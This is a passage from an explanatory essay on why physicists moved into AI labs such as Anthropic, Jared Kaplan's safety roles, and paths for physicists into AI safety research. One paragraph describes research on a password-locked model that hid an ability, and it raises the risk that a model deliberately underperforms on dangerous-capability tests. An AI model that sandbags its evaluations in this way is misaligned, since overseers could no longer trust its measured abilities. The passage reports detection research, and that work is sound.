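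Amodei gave a gentler version in Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He said the founders had been betting on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organization and wanted an organization devoted entirely to that. He described the seven as empirically minded people, many of whom had worked together in physics.

### Did the notes play a part?

The notes appeared in 2019, the year Kaplan joined OpenAI and less than two years before Anthropic existed, but the other founders' careers mostly rule them out as a step towards the company. Dario Amodei, Olah, Brown and Clark were all working in AI by 2016, and McCandlish was at OpenAI by 2018, so the notes cannot have drawn them into the field. Daniela Amodei came through former colleagues at Stripe, to help run an organization that she thought was "a little bit of a mess".

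Early employees are a more plausible audience for the notes, because Anthropic hired physicists from the start and Kaplan was writing for physicists. No founder or early employee is known to have said that they learned from the notes, but people rarely mention lecture notes in interviews, so this is only weak evidence that none did. Daniela Amodei did describe in-person teaching in 2022, when the company had about 35 people. Staff ran small courses for each other, and an expert on transformers would explain them at several levels, including an introductory one for the operations and policy teams.

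The notes more likely came out of Kaplan's own move from physics into AI. He had been talking about AI with Amodei for years, and he has taught courses on the foundations of deep learning at Johns Hopkins. Professors often learn a subject by teaching it, so writing the notes may have prepared Kaplan for OpenAI, but that is a guess from the order of events.

### Why physicists move to AI laboratories

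Amodei's explanation is that AI was a young field. He told Midha that a newcomer to biology needs years to absorb what others have found, but that in a fast-changing field, talented generalists can often outdo people with long experience, whose knowledge may even hold them back. Physicists were one source of such generalists. He added that Anthropic had statistics showing that hiring them worked, but he didn't give any.

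This is an argument for hiring clever outsiders in general, not only physicists. Daniela Amodei's list of successful recruits in 2022 also included neuroscientists and computational biologists. The company most needed engineers at the time, and many of its best engineers had never worked in machine learning. Brown had worried in 2016 that he was not good enough at mathematics to help with AI safety. He joined OpenAI after people there told him he could help by doing engineering.

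Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist who went to OpenAI, makes a more specific case in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*. Physicists build a simple model, test it, and use the result to improve the model. Deep learning suits this approach because researchers can run many experiments quickly, and much of the mathematics is familiar to physicists. Roberts also sees a direct use for statistical physics, which physicists use to derive the temperature and pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. He hopes to derive the behavior of a whole network from the statistics of its parameters in the same way, and has co-written a book that begins this work.

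Kaplan described another kind of advantage to Nature and Science Podcast. AI researchers remembered the "AI winter", the loss of confidence that followed the field's early promises, and were afraid to make ambitious claims. As a physicist, he had none of this "collective trauma". One of the founders said in their recorded conversation that physicists are very arrogant and so are always attempting ambitious things. This outlook may well have helped Kaplan take large models seriously. But people outside physics could also see the field afresh. Clark, a journalist, was plotting the progress of image recognition in 2014 and trying to get editors interested.

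The state of particle physics gave people a reason to leave. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no particle beyond the standard theory since. Also in 2012, the physicist Adam Falkowski predicted that jobs in the field would steadily decrease. He told Wolchover that he has since watched talented postdocs move to other research or to data science. Cari Cesarotti, a postdoc at the CERN laboratory who has yet to find a permanent job, thinks the pessimism is self-reinforcing, because people leave when they hear that the field is dead, and fewer remain to solve its problems.

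In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao gives a similar reason for leaving a postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic in October 2024. Yao wanted a field with more chances for young people. Theoretical physics had gone many years without new experiments, which made it hard to judge how important a piece of work was or to settle disagreements. Yao also considered quantum computing, but thought progress there depended mainly on better experimental hardware.

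Kaplan had a professorship, so poor job prospects explain his decision less well than a postdoc's. The Hertz Foundation still lists him as an associate professor at Johns Hopkins. He seems to have shared the frustration with slow progress, though. Poor prospects also don't explain why people choose AI in particular. Roberts says physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. AI offered them something closer to the research they had been doing.

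The physicists were also following each other. When an interviewer asked Roberts whether the influx was coincidence, herd behaviour or special aptitude, he said it was all three. He compared it to the 1940s, when physicists joined the Manhattan Project because it was the place to be. Anthropic's success may strengthen the effect. On the day its shares were due to start trading, the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 published a feature titled *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (2026), roughly "This generation of AI bigwigs all studied physics". The title exaggerates, as not even all of Anthropic's founders studied physics.

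Personal networks are the best-documented explanation for how physicists came to be among the founders. It is hard to say how much physics training matters for the physicists who came later, because nobody seems to have compared their numbers with those of mathematicians or chemists who made the same move. Most of the accounts also come from people whose move went well.

People who join an AI laboratory, even Anthropic, do not always go into AI safety. Yao describes being excited to see research immediately improve Claude's capabilities, and left for Google DeepMind after a year. About 40% of the reason was disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China, and most of the rest involved internal matters that Yao could not disclose.

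### The charge that the founders sped up AI

Some critics in the AI safety community say that the founders did capabilities research under the name of safety. By publishing the scaling laws and then GPT-3, they showed every competitor that larger models were worth building. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, when a few dozen still counted as large-scale, and that some colleagues would have preferred to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 then helped persuade DeepMind to put more resources into language models. The critics add that founding Anthropic created one more competitor in the race.

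Baidu's researchers had published power laws in 2017, so the knowledge would probably have come anyway. But Google's leaders, whose company had invented the transformer, declined to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. This suggests that large models arrived sooner because OpenAI was willing to spend the money, though nobody can say how much sooner.

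People at OpenAI often defended scaling up by arguing that waiting had its own danger, because chips would keep improving and whoever eventually scaled up would do so much more abruptly. Critics answer that large training runs also raise demand for chips, so manufacturers build more of them.

In their recorded conversation, the founders say that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, because good forecasts of AI progress would make others take the risks seriously. They also wanted to train models from human feedback, and small language models were not capable enough for that. One founder recalled doubting that the world needed another AI laboratory, and arguing for a long time that they should start a non-profit for safety research instead.

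The founders describe competition as a "race to the top". If a company does well while taking safety seriously, they argue, others will copy it, as carmakers copied seat belts. Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic needed models reasonably close to the state of the art but should not be "racing ahead". There is a good argument for staying close, because some safety problems appear only in capable models. But Anthropic no longer avoids racing ahead, since by its own account some of the Claude models released in 2026 advanced the frontier.

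### Kaplan's safety work since 2021

Kaplan helped develop Constitutional AI, one of Anthropic's first large research projects. Researchers write a list of principles instead of asking people to compare a model's answers. The model carries out a task, another copy of the model judges whether the result follows the principles, and training makes results that follow them more likely. Early versions were complicated. Kaplan and his colleagues simplified the method by making use of language models' skill at multiple-choice questions, and gave the judging model a prompt that told it what to look for.

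The constitution was about five pages long in 2023 and borrowed from the UN's declaration on human rights and Apple's terms of service. Anyone can read a list of principles and argue with it, which is harder to do with thousands of individual human ratings. But the method depends on how well the judging model understands the principles, and Amodei described good behaviour after training as a hope. A better-behaved model is also easier to sell, so the critics' complaint about human feedback applies to this method too.

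In October 2024 Anthropic made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of the policy that sets safety conditions for more powerful models. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, had first discussed the idea in late 2022. They began with a single cap on scaling that would last until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then replaced it with a series of thresholds. At each threshold, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities and has to strengthen its safety and security measures. Kaplan's job was to decide which assessments and precautions a model needed before release.

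The founders say the policy gives every team a reason to care about safety, because a lack of progress on safety can block a release. Critics object that it treats continued scaling as the default and leaves the company to judge its own risks. Kaplan's two roles illustrate the second objection. He had an interest in stronger models as chief science officer, but he also had to decide what would make them safe enough to release as Responsible Scaling Officer.

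## How should a physicist go about entering AI safety now?

In May 2016, three years before his own move, Kaplan talked with Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, about how to draw physicists into AI safety. Others have since followed much of his advice, mostly on a smaller scale than he had in mind.

### Kaplan's advice in 2016

Kaplan saw a trade-off between younger and older recruits, according to Open Philanthropy's notes. Undergraduates and new graduate students are open to changing careers and easier to persuade, but it is hard to tell which of them are talented. Postdocs and late-stage graduate students have a track record, but fewer of them want to switch. Junior people also have reasons to keep quiet about thinking of leaving.

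Those who do leave usually want better pay than a postdoc's, more practical work, or a clearer benefit to the world. Kaplan expected physicists to be hard to convince about AI safety, though the last motive might seem to draw them to it. Most did not think the subject important and did not know enough about it to follow the technical arguments. They had also seen people promote research programs based on results that turned out to be wrong, so many papers and some credible supporters would not impress them. They might also wonder why anyone was recruiting physicists instead of computer scientists.

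The proposal Kaplan and Karnofsky discussed most was a two-day conference on AI safety as a career. One version would bring together a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones. Another would win over senior physicists first, then have them speak at a second conference for junior ones. Kaplan thought graduate students would come, but warned that a conference meant to recruit people out of their field might seem odd.

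Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), a research organization, held its second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety in April 2026. *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* summarizes the workshop. In July 2025, PrincInt helped Apart Research run the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge, a weekend hackathon with $2,000 in prizes. Physicists who were new to AI could submit a written proposal or a literature review instead of code.

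Kaplan was less hopeful about research grants, because scientists tend to apply for grants that let them continue the same projects. He thought it might take tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to change what they work on. As of 2026, the physics-based safety groups are still small.

He also suggested scholarships for people learning machine learning. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) offers career transition grants, which *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends mainly to people in mid-career. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, is probably the closest thing to the prestigious summer program he wanted for undergraduates. It takes people from many fields and at many career stages, and its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, has a doctorate in physics.

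The doubts Kaplan described lasted for years. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as "very fringe". Academics have become more receptive as the idea of transformative AI has spread.

### Three kinds of work

A physicist can run experiments on large models, develop theory, or do engineering. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, warns that theory has the fewest jobs. Physicists may be drawn to theory anyway, and several groups now want them.

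One of these is PIRAMID, a research division that PrincInt launched in 2026. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes three teams, which work on learning theory, interpretability tools and artificial data. The tools team's search for small changes to a model's weights that strongly affect its behavior is a good example of experimental research on large models. The team doesn't specify the behavior in advance. Each change adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that means choosing 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

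PIRAMID tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The method recovered 85% of the hidden performance with fewer than 64 prompts. This matters for safety because a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. But researchers had planted the password, so they already knew the model had a hidden ability.

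On the theoretical side, PIRAMID studies the empirical neural tangent kernel, K = JJᵀ. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs, with a row for each output on each example and a column for each parameter. The leading eigenvectors of K are the patterns across the data that a small step of gradient descent changes most. Multiplying one of these eigenvectors by Jᵀ gives the matching direction in parameter space.

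The team tried this on networks trained to add numbers on a clock face, which such networks are known to do with sines and cosines. The leading eigenvectors matched those waves, and the match improved fastest around when the network went from memorizing its examples to solving new ones. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions of equal size. In a language model, the eigenvectors also matched grammatical features better than principal component analysis did, but that model had only 270 million parameters.

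Timaeus and Simplex, two other research groups, start from different theories. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which deals with models like the earlier y = abx, where the loss is lowest along a curve, ab = 2, instead of at one point. Near the minimum, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With two parameters, λ is 1 for an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum and ½ for the curve. Researchers can track λ during training to look for changes in a network's structure that the loss might not reveal.

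Simplex uses computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed. If a process with hidden states generates a sequence, the best possible predictor must track the probability of each hidden state. A typical project is to train a small transformer on such a sequence and check whether those probabilities can be read off its internal activity.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on problems closer to pure mathematics. One is estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. About three million tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. That is not enough for a model with billions of users, and nobody can run the 3 × 10³⁰ tests needed to show that the rate is below 10⁻³⁰. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account by a doctoral researcher with a background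 in statistical physics, explains the alternative, which is to analyze the network. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and the analysis shows that each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, then the probability of all three is below 10⁻³⁰. The hard part is showing that the conditions are independent, because if they always occur together, the bound is only 10⁻¹⁰.

Engineering can also be research. Having only a few parts active at a time can make a network easier to interpret, but PIRAMID cites estimates that transformers with mostly zero weights cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to train as ordinary ones of equal quality. Graphics processors do arithmetic quickly but are slow to fetch numbers from memory, so PIRAMID computes feature vectors when they are needed instead of storing them all. Its billion-parameter model has about 130,000 features per layer but needs five to ten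 times as much data as an ordinary model.

### How ambitious should interpretability be?

PIRAMID aims to make AI systems transparent enough that researchers can make reliable statements about their internal computations. The hope is that general principles of learning will still apply when architectures change. Kaplan, himself a physicist, has said that interpretability is more like biology. If he is right, researchers should expect to find many specific mechanisms and few general laws.

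*Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the physics approach is more likely to answer the deepest questions about AI, but concedes that the approach might not produce anything directly usable. That is a serious drawback if powerful systems arrive soon.

PIRAMID does have nearer-term goals, such as detecting hidden behaviors, and says that partial understanding can be useful. Still, a physicist who joins such a project should ask what practical test it could pass within a year or so, because an elegant theory of toy networks may never apply to the systems people are worried about.

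### The dispute over recruiting physicists

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the strongest call for physicists in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy. Those who pick a hard problem and get nowhere leave or lose funding, so the field keeps the people who picked easy ones and have results to show. Others briefly notice the hard problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier.

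Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He says making progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a "physics postdoc". In the comments he explained that he cared less about raw intelligence than about how much applied mathematics physicists know, which lets them notice when a problem resembles a familiar one and borrow its tools. He wanted physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

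One commenter replied that people had already tried this and it hadn't worked. His first example was Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI and, in the commenter's view, stuck to techniques he already knew. But Aaronson is only one person, and he is a theoretical computer scientist. The second example was a symposium in France for mathematics olympiad medalists and students from the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective universities. The commenter found that the people who later did well in the field were the motivated ones who already cared about AI risk, not the top students.

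This is useful evidence against choosing people by talent alone, but weak evidence about physicists with doctorates. Wentworth's argument depends on years of technical study, which the students lacked. Another commenter who knew the French efforts pointed out that the organizers had not tried to recruit doctoral students.

Wentworth's own example is no better. He points to the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who he says saw ways to approach the hard problems. People who chose to attend such a conference were bound to be unusually interested in those problems, and he names no results they achieved. A later reviewer also said that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that much of what he criticizes is a sensible preference for solvable problems.

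Neither side has tested the claim. In a fair test, reviewers would compare the work of physicists with that of other researchers of similar experience and motivation, without knowing who had done it. Until someone does that, a physics doctorate is a reason to give a person a chance, but weak evidence that they will succeed where others have failed.

### A practical path

A physicist who has worked through an introduction like Kaplan's knows most of the mathematics. The next things to study are transformers, reinforcement learning and training from human feedback, along with PyTorch, the standard software for building networks. 80,000 Hours says learning more mathematics is generally much less important than programming and practical machine learning. It recommends an introductory course on alignment and ARENA, a course with exercises in safety engineering. Someone heading for theory needs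 less engineering but more knowledge of the safety problems.

The next step is to build something. Reproducing a published result is good practice because the work can be checked against a known answer. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it was probably interested in interviewing research engineers who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager wanted people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks.

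Those tests predate today's coding agents, which can do much of this work. A reproduction is now weaker evidence of its author's ability unless the author can explain the choices and find the mistakes. It is probably better to reproduce one result quickly and then ask a small new question about it. Kaplan's habit of asking how much, and how much better, is a good way to find one. The question should have an answer that the results could prove wrong, and the author should publish the code and a short account of what happened, including what failed.

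After that, it is time to apply, even if the preparation feels incomplete. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises trying for a fellowship before a degree, since fellowships teach safety research more directly. Its author was rejected by the training organization BlueDot and now teaches for it. A second doctorate makes little sense for most physicists, because much of a doctorate's value is practice in running one's own research, which they have already had.

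MATS is the obvious place for someone who wants a mentor. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* recommends working on the project during the program instead of applying for jobs, because a good reference from the mentor is worth more. The participant who wrote it had no doctorate and no first-author papers at major conferences, so a physicist with a strong publication record may need the reference less. But references from other physicists can't say much about someone's judgment in AI safety.

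Theorists usually start at ARC with a ten-week visit, which can lead to a permanent job. ARC is especially interested in theoretical physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a shorter visit, which the writer got through a physics postdoc he had met at a workshop on AI and physics. He spent two weeks on small problems that suited his background, including days of arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. Kaplan said in 2016 that physicists often find jobs in other fields through their peers, and this seems to be true of AI safety too, so workshops are worth attending even for people who don't learn much from the talks.

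Some habits from physics get in the way. Theorists may spend a year perfecting one result, when a rough experiment could show in a week that the idea is wrong. They are used to well-posed problems, but in AI safety it is often unclear what to measure. They also like to explain a result by deriving it from the beginning, but colleagues usually want to hear the result first.

The most tempting mistake is to treat an analogy as an explanation. Words such as "universality" and "phase transition" have exact meanings in physics that may not carry over to neural networks. For example, one physicist who moved to industry has described the Chinchilla result as a renormalization-style argument, though Hoffmann and colleagues obtained the result by fitting curves to hundreds of training runs.

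### Does a slow retraining still make sense?

In January 2026, Kaplan told Wolchover that there was about a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He expected AI to write papers as good as those of Nima Arkani-Hamed, his former supervisor, or Edward Witten, and to do so "pretty autonomously". He also said he doesn't think much about plans beyond the next couple of years.

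*The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*, a reply on the physics blog 4gravitons, grants Kaplan's claim about the technology but disputes its consequence for theorists. Universities hire people who can win grants, and AI can't apply for one. Administrators who want to cut physics can use AI as an excuse long before it is as good as Witten. Physicists will adopt it unevenly, with some subfields banning it and others depending on it. The blogger suspects that studying under someone as brilliant and charismatic as Arkani-Hamed gave Kaplan a distorted picture of how academia rewards merit.

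This is a good argument about university jobs, but it is less comforting about AI safety, where much of the work happens at companies that build AI and have strong reasons to use it. The technology is still impressive. A reader's comment under the post mentions a 2026 paper in which GPT-5.2 conjectured and then proved a formula for gluon scattering, close to the subject Kaplan worked on as a student.

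*Discussion summary* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a different objection from physicists who met at the Kavli Institute in Santa Barbara. They said the claim that AI will "solve" physics in some number of years is ill-defined, because physics keeps making new testable predictions even after it has explained an observation. They added that progress is mostly limited by the wait for large experiments, not by a lack of ideas. AI safety lacks this limit, since many of its experiments run entirely on computers. A physicist who spends three years learning to run them may find that AI agents by then do it better and more cheaply.

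80,000 Hours argues that personal fit should matter more than AI timelines in deciding whether to do a doctorate, partly because students can do useful research along the way. That was easier to accept when 80,000 Hours had the end of the 2030s in mind. A machine learning doctorate takes four to six years, so a physicist who started one in 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. A physicist who instead spends several months on study and a small project, then does a fellowship, loses much less time if the forecasts are right and can still start a doctorate if they are wrong.

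Newcomers most lack judgment about which research is worth doing, and they will not learn it from a few months of exercises. That is a reason to start working with experienced safety researchers before feeling ready.
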